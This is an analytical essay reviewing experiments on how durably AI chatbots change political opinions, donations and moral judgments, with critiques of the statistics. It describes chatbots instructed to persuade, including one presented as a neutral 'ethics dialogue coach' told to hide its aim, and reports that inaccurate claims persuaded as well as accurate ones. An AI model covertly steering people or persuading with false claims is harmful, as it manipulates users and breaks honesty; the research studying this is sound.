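Political opinions have so far proved less durable than doubts about conspiracy theories. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to argue for one of 707 set positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee.

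The researchers surveyed people again a month after the first experiment. Conversations with GPT-4o had initially moved people by roughly 9 points. After a month, 36% of the effect remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another, which is 3 or 4 points. The conversations were initially 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by GPT-4o that other participants read. But the share of the effect left after a month was slightly smaller than the half that Coppock and colleagues found for opinion articles.

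### Chatbots against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared chatbots with human experts. Online participants were matched with an AI or a human persuader, who tried by text to win them over to one of ten positions on UK policy. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

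The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to world champion debaters. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research each. In a separate experiment, they used 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary workers could win £1,000.

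| Human persuaders | Their immediate effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

After the first contest, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool, where they practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect afterwards was 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's. The improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

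These results come from text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in speech, face to face, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them.

### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In one version of the experiment, the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

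The restrictions also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains much of the AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could not detect a difference between human and AI persuaders. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the AI was slower and briefer, people rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

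The evidence that message volume matters is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. The researchers controlled the speed and length of the messages, which reduced the number of claims along with anything else that a short message leaves out. The 2025 experiments give the claims explanation some independent support. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models instructed to imitate the story-sharing canvassers were less persuasive than those given only the basic instruction.

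In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and inaccurate claims were just as likely to leave people feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants' ratings of how far their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little to the effect, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

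These possibilities differ in whether the person understands why he holds his new opinion. Suppose the man in the carbon tax example changed his mind because one of the 37 claims dealt with people who, like him, drive a long way to work. He has a reason that he might still be able to give months later. If he was instead impressed by how much the chatbot had to say, he has accepted the conclusion without a reason of his own.

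### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants to a follow-up survey, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered the same questions again about each issue they had discussed, usually about ten months after the conversation. The table compares the immediate and delayed effects of the same conversations.

| Persuader | Just after | 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval | Retained share |
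| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

Only the AI still had a detectable effect, and its lead over the humans had shrunk to 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4). If the man with the carbon tax had responded like the average participant, he would have gone from 40 to about 53 during the conversation and fallen back to about 42 by the following year.

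About 31% of the 4,055 people in those experiments did not answer the follow-up. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, so dropout probably did not create the AI's lead. The lead also remained when Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted the returning participants to account for those who were missing, and when they allowed for how far uneven dropout could have shifted the result.

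Those checks support only the comparison between AI and humans. If everyone who did not return for the follow-up had lost the whole effect, the worst case considered for the conspiracy study, the AI's remaining effect would be about 1.3 points, or 10% of the original. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, though they analysed it with the statistical models they had registered for the immediate results.

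Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by careless answers or a wish to please the researchers. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained were a real change of opinion, but it does not apply to the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may never have been one. If so, people kept more than 14% of the real change.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers tested whether the AI could get people to act. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

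About four and a half months later, the same people received another £1 and decided again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

The donation result came after a shorter delay than most of the opinion results, but this is weak evidence that effects on actions fade faster than effects on opinions. The second donation was a fresh choice, and someone who gave generously the first time may have felt that they had already done their part. Effects on opinions and actions can also be unrelated at the start. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that measured both and found no correlation between them.

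### Why the AI's effect might have faded faster

The share of the effect that lasted was at least as large for the AI as for the humans, though Hackenburg and colleagues had a reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster. Someone who gets a long reply at once has less opportunity to question each claim than someone who waits for a short one. According to the elaboration model, changes of mind based on less careful thought should not last as long.

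This is only weak evidence against the expectation, because so little of either effect remained. Given the reported intervals, both retained shares could be as high as 26%, and they could also be equal. If both were 10%, for example, the AI's remaining effect would be 1.3 points and the humans' 0.7, and those values and the gap between them all fall inside the intervals. A difference in how fast the effects faded would have been much easier to see after a week or a month.

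The slowed-down AI used the same kinds of models on the same issues as the fast AI but gave people more time to think about fewer claims. If careful thought makes opinions last, a larger share of the slow AI's effect should remain, even though that effect was smaller to begin with. This is a better test than comparing AI with humans, because debaters and canvassers also differ from a chatbot in what they choose to say.

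An adviser could also leave users to come up with the opposing arguments themselves. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) describes dialogues in which some people argued for their own side against an AI, while others had to argue for the side they opposed. Those who argued for their own side heard the opposing case from the AI and immediately became more sympathetic to their opponents. A small follow-up suggested that those who argued for the opposing side gained less at first but later became better at seeing its perspective, and that this gain lasted longer.

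The pattern resembles a sleeper effect, and we would expect it if people remember arguments better when they have had to come up with them. However, the follow-up was exploratory, and too few people in the group without AI returned for that group to be a reliable baseline.

### What "a third persists" means for voters

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved people's preferences about 2 to 3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's candidate. Roughly a third of this effect persisted a month later, which Vargiu and Nai take as evidence that the shifts were not just volatile.

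The figure of a third is not a retained share in the sense used so far. In the supplement to Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, it is the slope of a line relating each person's later change to their immediate change:

$$(t_2 - t_0) = b_0 + b_1 (t_1 - t_0) + b_2 t_0$$

Here t₀, t₁ and t₂ are a person's ratings before the conversation, just after it and more than a month later. For candidate preference, the estimated slope b₁ was 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44. This means that people who moved 10 points during the conversation were typically still 3.4 points from where they started more than a month later. About 16% of participants did not return, and b₁ fell to 0.25 when the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original views.

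Lin and colleagues chose this method because it can detect a small lasting effect more reliably than a comparison between groups. In their simulated experiments, the slope was statistically significant in 85% of cases and the difference between groups in 41%. But they assumed in these simulations that the chatbot's arguments caused all of the change during a conversation.

Real people can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to which side the chatbot argued. Half an hour of questions about the election might make a voter think and move towards Harris, whichever candidate the chatbot supported. If she stays there, her change still raises the slope.

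The direct comparison between people assigned to the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots gives a lower and less certain figure. At the follow-up, the difference in candidate preference was 26% of its original size and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The original difference was 2 to 3 points, so 26% of it is less than one point.

The two methods can give very different results for voting intentions. For the probability of voting for Trump, the slope was 0.63, which suggests that nearly two thirds of the effect lasted, yet the difference between the groups fell from 2.22 percentage points to 0.04. For Harris, the slope was lower, at 0.50, but the difference barely fell, from 3.06 points to 2.97. The later differences have margins of error of about 2.5 points either way, so they do not show that the pro-Trump effect disappeared while the pro-Harris effect lasted. The results are still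 enough to show that the slope cannot be used as a measure of the share of the effect retained.

### Four conversations in four weeks

People who use an AI adviser usually talk to it more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's influence on politics may depend on how often people talk to it, since a single conversation has so little lasting effect. Their participants had about four conversations each, but usually on different issues, so the experiments do not show what happens when someone returns to the same subject.

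*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations closer to ordinary use. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked with a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Each person kept the same topic and model throughout. The chatbot had instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and not to let them change the subject. The website also encouraged people to ask for details, offer counterarguments and question the chatbot's certainty.

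After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also wrote at least 50 words about what they now thought. Researchers could use these answers to study whether people report less change each week or whether their written reasons become more like the chatbot's.

The dataset cannot show how long changes of opinion last after the AI is withdrawn. There was no control group, and participants never rated their opinion on the topic before a conversation, so nobody can calculate how much their opinions changed. They gave every rating straight after a conversation with the AI, and no survey followed the fourth conversation. Carrillo and colleagues also kept only people who completed every session, out of 2,644 who had registered. Those who found the chatbot tiresome or unconvincing may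 have been the most likely to quit.

One of the sample written answers that Carrillo and colleagues publish reads like an encyclopaedia entry on climate change, with bullet points. It looks as if the participant pasted it from a website or another chatbot. Anyone using these answers as evidence of what participants understood would first have to establish who wrote them.

The best available clue about repetition comes from the experiment on climate messages, where three messages initially had more effect than one, but the advantage was gone by eight weeks. Those messages did not respond to the reader. A chatbot that remembers and answers a person's earlier objections might do better, but the studies so far have not tested this.

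### Why these results do not make a decay curve

The main follow-ups of persuasive conversations with AI now cover delays from one month to ten.

| Subject | AI | Delay | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants' own conspiracy theories | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | Nearly all |
| 2024 presidential candidates | Several models | More than a month | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
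| UK political issues, 2025 experiments | GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| UK policy, 2026 experiments | Six models | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

A constant rate of decay can't be used to estimate, from the two UK results, how much of the effect remains after three or six months. If people lost the same fraction of the effect every month, and 42% remained after the first, less than 0.02% would remain after ten, but the 2026 experiments found 14%. A single curve through both results would have to fall steeply at first and then stay nearly flat for a long time, like the one Hill and colleagues estimated for presidential advertisements.

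That shape is plausible, but these studies cannot establish it, because they differ in much more than the delay. The 2025 experiments covered hundreds of issues and tried eight styles of persuasion. The 2026 experiments covered ten issues, used mostly newer models and a single style that relied on supplying information, and had conversations that were about five minutes longer. The subject may also matter a lot, since the conspiracy study found a larger effect at two months than any of the political effects at one month.

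In the 2026 follow-up, people who had talked to debaters or ordinary workers answered about ten months later, and people from the canvassers' experiment answered after about five. A difference between the groups could reflect the persuaders or the mix of models as easily as the extra months. No one surveyed these participants in between, so the timing of the drop from 12.9 points to 1.9 is unknown.

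## Moral judgments two weeks after talking to a chatbot

People tie their moral views to who they are, so those views might be harder for a chatbot to change than an opinion about a tax. Three experiments from 2026 tested this with conversations about right and wrong, or about how firmly to hold one's beliefs, and followed people for two weeks. In all three, the conversation changed people's answers and some effect remained at the follow-up, though how much is less certain than the papers suggest.

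*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot's influence grew after the conversation. The researchers recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong and gave them eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. For each scenario, participants rated how immoral the act was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. The chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating in four of the eight conversations, and chatted about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs, in the other four. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight scenarios again.

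The chatbot tried to make people more lenient if their first rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It was described in its instructions as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and was told never to reveal the direction. It mostly used questions and comparisons, for instance about the manager's motives and whether anyone could undo the harm.

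Teng and colleagues measured the result with a persuasion index, which is the change in the intended direction divided by the first rating. For example, a fall from 8 to 7 after a push toward leniency scores 1/8, or 0.125. The average index was 0.087 straight after the conversations and 0.158 two weeks later.

### Did the effect grow?

The index nearly doubled, but the figure for the neutral conversations also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. Subtracting that figure from the index leaves 0.107 at first and 0.128 later, so most of the apparent growth disappears. Those two differences also don't come from exactly the same people.

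Teng and colleagues also compared the ratings given straight after the conversation with those given two weeks later and found no significant difference. With 47 people, they could easily have missed modest growth, but the comparison does not support the claim that the effect grew.

That claim rests on Cohen's d, a measure of effect size. Here it should be the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, a measure of how much they vary from person to person. The published values of d rise over the two weeks, but they don't fit the published significance tests. For the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed to be stricter on at least one scenario, the average rating rose by 1.25 points, with a published d of 1.576 and a p-value of 0.001. An effect that large in 26 people would give a far smaller p-value. If 1.576 is the standard deviation, this p-value and the others for these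 26 people come out right. The values published as effect sizes therefore appear to be standard deviations. The last column of the table gives the effect sizes recalculated on that assumption.

| Chatbot's direction | Average change, just after and two weeks later | Published d | Change divided by published d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter (26 people) | 1.25, then 1.48 | 1.576, then 2.269 | 0.79, then 0.65 |
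| More lenient (same 26 people) | 0.39, then 0.53 | 0.735, then 1.038 | 0.54, then 0.51 |
| More lenient (all 47 people) | 0.50, then 0.67 | 0.826, then 1.052 | 0.61, then 0.64 |

On this reading, the changes grew a little on average but also varied more, so the effect sizes fell in two rows and barely rose in the third. These results don't establish a rise that theories of the sleeper effect would need to explain.

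### Ratings that drift back to the middle

Some of the change could also be regression to the mean, already a concern in the conspiracy study. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more typical one next time. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so this drift would count as persuasion.

The control scenarios don't fully remove the problem. Their average first rating was about 5.5, near the middle of the scale, while the scenarios on which the chatbot urged leniency started at about 7.5 and those on which it urged strictness at 3.2. In the control average, high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up partly cancel out. The persuasion index makes this worse, because in the control condition it counts every rise as positive and every fall as negative. Take two scenarios with first ratings of 8 and 3 that drift to 7 and 4 with no persuasion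 at all:

$$\text{index with the persuading chatbot} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.23$$

$$\text{index in the control condition} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.10$$

The invented ratings moved identically, yet the chatbot appears to have an effect of about 0.13, as large as the whole difference at the real follow-up. The real ratings may have drifted less, though.

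Teng and colleagues checked for drift by splitting the control scenarios into those initially rated above 5 and those initially rated below 5. Neither set's ratings changed significantly over the five-minute conversation, but the ratings that the chatbot had targeted did. This is good evidence that the immediate effect was more than drift.

Over the next two weeks, ratings of control scenarios that started above 5 fell significantly (p = 0.005), which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted independently of regression. But if the control ratings fell towards the persuaded ones, the gap between them narrowed, which means the effect decayed under the definition used so far. Their check compares the first rating with the second and the second with the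 third. Comparing the first with the third, in scenarios that started equally high, would show how much of the effect was left.

The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Five minutes spent considering both sides of a case might move them the same way, even with a chatbot that had no goal, and no analysis of these data can rule that out. Assigning the direction of the push at random at every starting rating would separate the effect of persuasion from those of reflection and drift.

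The conversations had less effect on how much punishment people wanted. The chatbot shifted their answers modestly at first, but two weeks later the overall punishment index no longer differed from the control condition. The chatbot had been instructed to target only the immorality ratings, and people can reasonably judge blame and punishment differently.

### Rules and outcomes

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to change people's general moral outlook rather than their verdict on one scenario. They gave two versions of GPT-4o opposing outlooks. One was rule-based (deontological), holding that some acts are wrong even if they would lead to a better result. The other was outcome-based (utilitarian), holding that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. If a self-driving car must crash, a deontologist might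 forbid deliberately sacrificing a pedestrian, while a utilitarian would choose whichever crash killed the fewest people.

In the first of the two studies, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again alone.

Someone who rejects a harmful act may be following a rule or may just doubt that the act would do much good. To separate these, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. In half of the dilemmas, the harm brings a greater benefit, so the two outlooks disagree. In the other half it doesn't, so both outlooks reject it. Write R₁ for the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the outlooks disagree, and R₂ for the share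 when they agree. The outcome-based inclination U and the rule-based inclination D are then:

$$U = R_2 - R_1 \qquad\qquad D = \frac{R_1}{1 - U}$$

Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts with little benefit and six of the ten with a large benefit has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A person can therefore score high on both. The table uses the paper's rescaled scores, which typically differ from the average by about 1 point.

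| Inclination | Chatbot | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcome-based | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Outcome-based | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Outcome-based | Rule-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |

Each chatbot strengthened its own moral outlook in the people who used it. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the best available comparison is between the two chatbots' groups. After two weeks, about 57% of the initial gap between them remained for rule-based inclination (0.50 of 0.88 points) and 83% for outcome-based inclination (0.83 of 1.00). Because the chatbots pushed the two groups in different directions, the share either group retained on its own could be different.

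The rise in rule-based judgment partly faded over the two weeks, with a drop of 0.23 points (p = 0.017). Outcome-based judgment fell by 0.16 points, which was not significant (p = 0.116). Lyu and colleagues conclude that durability depends on the type of moral principle, but the study doesn't show that one type lasts better than the other. The two drops differ by only 0.07 points, and judging by the published tests, the margin of error on that difference is around 0.27 either way.

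Lyu and colleagues also argue that participants had internalized the arguments, because the effects outlasted the conversation. Participants answered alone two weeks later, with no chatbot to please, which is some evidence against mere compliance. But they answered the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, and some may have remembered their verdicts.

A second study gives better evidence on whether the chatbots changed moral judgments more generally, though it had no later follow-up. After discussing the dilemmas with a chatbot or judging them alone, 274 Americans rated 11 policies that the chatbots had not mentioned, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclinations, which went with less willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. Since the policies come from both left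 and right, people may have become more reluctant to approve any active change that could violate a rule. The outcome-based chatbot had no indirect effect on any policy. These are mediation estimates, with the same weaknesses as those from the Deliberative Polls.

### Twelve minutes on being wrong

In the third experiment, reported in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), Mahjabin and Baten tried to increase intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision, without aiming at any particular verdict. They randomly assigned 400 Americans to a structured conversation with GPT-4.1 about humility or to a similar one about firefighters, pets or health care. The humility conversation had three stages of about four minutes each, in which people explained the idea in their own words, applied it to situations,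 and then came up with their own examples. At each turn the chatbot responded briefly and asked one open question.

Participants rated six statements measuring humility, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", from 1 to 7. Humility rose by 0.187 points more in the treated group than in the control group. Two weeks later the estimated effect was again 0.187 points, so about 100% of the estimated effect remained.

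The estimate is less precise than this suggests. The 95% interval for the difference between the immediate and later effects runs from −0.092 to 0.091. At its upper end, the effect would have lost:

$$\frac{0.091}{0.187} \approx 0.49$$

So the effect could have shrunk or grown by nearly half. Mahjabin and Baten accurately say that it persisted "without detectable decay", but it could still have decayed substantially.

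The treated group's scores fell from 0.26 points above their starting level just after the conversation to about 0.14 points above it two weeks later. The control group's scores fell by about the same amount, from 0.073 points above their starting level to 0.045 below it, which is why the effect appears unchanged. Of the 400 participants, 346 completed all three surveys.

The paper is also unusual in indicating how many people changed. Just after the conversation, 14.5% of the treated group had improved by more than measurement error would normally produce, compared with 4.5% of the control group. Most people gained little or nothing that the questionnaire could reliably detect, partly because scores already averaged 5.9 out of 7 at the start.

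It is harder to know what the people who improved had gained. The conversation taught them to notice the limits of their knowledge, be open to opposing views and revise beliefs when the evidence is strong, and in the questionnaire they were asked whether they did these things. Someone could learn that humility is admirable, describe themselves as humble for two weeks and still argue as stubbornly as before. Mahjabin and Baten agree that behaviour should be tested, but they note that such tests are hard to design because a person may concede a point only to avoid a quarrel.

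### Pushing a verdict and prompting reflection

These experiments can't support the conclusion that reflection lasts better than persuasion. The humility effect held up at least as well as the effects on moral outlooks, but the experiments measured these outcomes on different scales, and the chatbots differed in more than style.

The chatbots also don't divide neatly into directive and reflective, because a conversation full of questions can still be directive if the designer has chosen where it should end. The Hong Kong chatbot asked open questions, but its instructions fixed the direction in advance. Participants rated it as no more convincing than the chatbot that talked about pets, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that they hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them. Mahjabin and Baten's chatbot let people choose their own examples, but it was also designed to make them humbler.

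Chatbots that push people seem to change more minds at first than balanced ones do. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of people changed their opinion while talking with a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants across three groups, and these figures cover only changes during the conversations. A chatbot that tells people what to do may not need to give reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and the advice swayed them equally well with or without reasons.

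However, a chatbot can influence people without giving a verdict. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), some participants discussed dilemmas with a "thinking partner" instructed never to recommend an answer, while others read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in each dilemma. The conversations still shifted people's value priorities towards a more personal focus, but only temporarily.

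A fair test would give people the same scenarios and randomly assign them to a chatbot that argues for a verdict, one that asks questions with no set direction, or a neutral conversation. Researchers would need to record how far each person's ratings moved in either direction, because opposite changes would cancel out in the average, as some did in Dallas. They would also need to record whether each person gave the same answer two weeks later.

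### One week and eighteen weeks

An effect that lasts two weeks is more than a passing mood or a wish to agree with the chatbot during the conversation. But some people can still remember their earlier answers after two weeks, and the political studies show how much an effect can fade over several months. The remaining effects may also have still been shrinking, which a single follow-up cannot detect.

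Some effects can weaken within a week. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o discuss transgender rights with Americans in terms of each person's own moral values, such as fairness or loyalty. A control group had no conversation. The table shows the effects, adjusted for dropout and other differences between the groups.

| Outcome | Just after | One week later |
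| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards transgender people, 0 to 100 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with statements about rights | 0.09 | 0.09 |

None of the later effects in the table was statistically significant, but not all of them shrank. The estimated effect on agreement with rights stayed the same and lost significance because fewer people answered. The effect on willingness to act nearly disappeared, much as the effect on donations did in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. More than half of each group missed the second survey, so even these adjusted figures are uncertain.

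Sheen's master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), reports the longest follow-up on a moral question, which was whether buying and selling kidneys should be legal. A GPT-3.5 chatbot argued for legal sales by appealing to overall welfare, moral duty, emotion or a story, while a control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. Of the 632 people who started, 499 answered again after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen.

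People who talked to the chatbot were more favourable than the control group straight after the conversation and one week later, but the difference was no longer significant at seven and eighteen weeks. Sheen nevertheless reports long-term change, because at eighteen weeks the treated group was significantly above its own starting level and the control group was not. This does not establish that the two groups differed, especially as the treated group was about three times as large, so a smaller change could reach significance.

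At eighteen weeks, the treated group was 0.32 points above its starting level on a 9-point scale, and the control group was 0.04 below. The difference of 0.36 has a margin of error of about half a point, so the chatbot's influence may have disappeared or lasted in full, at the immediate gain of about 0.57.

In a second experiment, on kidney sales and free trade, Sheen asked people a week later to write down an argument the chatbot had made. Those who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed their minds slightly more (a correlation of 0.12). How accurately they remembered the argument was unrelated to how much they had changed their minds (−0.01).

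## Whether a lasting conclusion shows that its reasons were understood

Some researchers treat a lasting change of mind as a sign that people took in the reasons for it, as Costello and his colleagues did with conspiracy beliefs and Lyu and colleagues did with moral judgments. Applied to one person, the argument looks like this:

1. People who understand why a conclusion holds tend to keep it.
2. This person has kept the conclusion.
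3. So this person probably understood why it holds.

The two premises don't establish the conclusion, although the first is plausible and the experiments on careful thought lend it some support. People with pneumonia tend to cough, but most people with a cough don't have pneumonia, because colds and smoke also cause coughing. A doctor who wants to infer pneumonia from a cough needs to know how common coughing is among people without pneumonia. To infer understanding from a lasting conclusion, we similarly need to know how often people keep conclusions they accepted without understanding the reasons.

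### What a lasting conclusion is worth as evidence

Take 100 people who came to support a carbon tax after talking to a chatbot. Fifty understood the reasons and fifty took the chatbot's word for it. Two months later, 60% of those who understood still support the tax, and so do 40% of those who only accepted it. That makes 30 people and 20 people. If we pick one of these 50 remaining supporters at random, the chance that this person understood is 30 in 50, or 60%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

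$$P(\text{understood} \mid \text{lasted}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

Our estimate before the follow-up would have been 50%, so the result changed it by only ten points. The size of the change depends on the difference between the two rates of persistence. The table shows the estimates for other invented rates, again starting from 50%.

| Keep it if they understood | Keep it if they only accepted | Chance of understanding if it lasted | Chance of understanding if it faded |
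| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

If people who understood the reasons and people who didn't keep the conclusion at the same rate, the follow-up is no evidence of understanding, even if most people kept the conclusion for years. In the last row nearly everybody keeps it, so keeping it is weak evidence of understanding, and losing it is more informative. The result also depends on how many people understood at the start. If only 20 of the 100 had understood, then at the original rates 12 of them and 32 of the other 80 would still support the tax. The chance that a remaining supporter had understood would be 12 in 44, or about 27%.

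The follow-ups of AI conversations don't supply the real rates. Researchers would have to establish who understood the reasons at the end of the conversation and then count who kept the conclusion, but most studies report averages. Chaiken's students allow a very rough estimate. Those with a reason to think about the likable administrator's topic kept all of their change for ten days, and those without one kept about 64%. If we pretend that these are the proportions of people who kept a conclusion with and without understanding it, a lasting conclusion raises the probability that someone understood the reasons from 50% to 1/1.64, or 61%. That is probably too high, since many people who have a reason to think about an argument still don't understand it.

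Surveying the same people again at four months wouldn't do much to show whether they understood the reasons for the conclusion. Someone who kept it for two months out of loyalty to the adviser will probably keep it for four out of the same loyalty.

### Why people keep conclusions they don't understand

A conclusion may last because the person still trusts the adviser. The man in the carbon tax example remembers that the chatbot's answer supported the tax, has had no bad experience with the chatbot since, and gives the same answer. He might drop the conclusion if he learned that a company with a stake in the tax had paid for the chatbot, while someone with his own reasons would have less cause to. In the Turkish experiment on joining the European Union, support even grew among students who had read weak arguments and thought about how expert the professor was.

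A conclusion may also last because the person feels committed to it. Most of these studies ask for a rating as soon as the conversation ends, and a person who has put a new view on record may want to stand by it. Expecting to speak up later may also preserve an opinion. In four studies published in 1990, Boninger and colleagues found that attitude change lasted longer in people who expected to pass a message on to someone else. Lassiter, Pezzo and Apple repeated the experiment in *The Transmitter-Persistence Effect* and found the effect only among people who then didn't get to pass the message on. They attributed this to unfinished tasks staying on people's minds. The original team disputed this in *Effects of Transmitter Tuning on Attitude Change Persistence*, partly because they thought the new experimental condition was ambiguous. The dispute also bears on Chaiken's result, because the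 students whose opinions lasted were the ones expecting a discussion.

A conclusion can also last because nobody argues with it. If the man's friends and colleagues never mention carbon taxes, he can stay at 60 for a year without needing a reason. During a campaign, people hear their opinions about presidential candidates challenged every day, but someone who has given up an obscure conspiracy theory may not hear it defended again for months. This could be part of why the political effects faded faster than the conspiracy effects, and if so, the difference has more to do with what people heard afterwards than with how well they understood the reasons.

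### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People can even keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was invented, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated it in two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all of them female. According to a later paper by two of the same researchers, the students had to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a measure of social sensitivity. The researchers told each student that she had done well or badly, then explained that they had chosen her result in advance, at random.

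The students understood and accepted this explanation, but their ratings of their own ability and predictions of their future performance still followed the false result. In the second experiment, other students watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, and they too kept judging the performer by a score they knew to be meaningless. A longer explanation that also described belief perseverance generally did remove students' mistaken beliefs about themselves.

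In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) looked for the cause. They gave Stanford students the files of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including each man's answers to a risk-taking test. The successful man was the risk-taker in half the sets and the cautious one in the other half. Some students explained in writing the pattern they had found. The researchers then told most of the students that the files were fictitious, and asked everyone what they personally believed about risk-taking and success.

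In one measure, students predicted how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new test questions. The table shows the difference between the two student groups' predictions, calculated from the published averages for the second experiment.

| Students | Gap between the two sets, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
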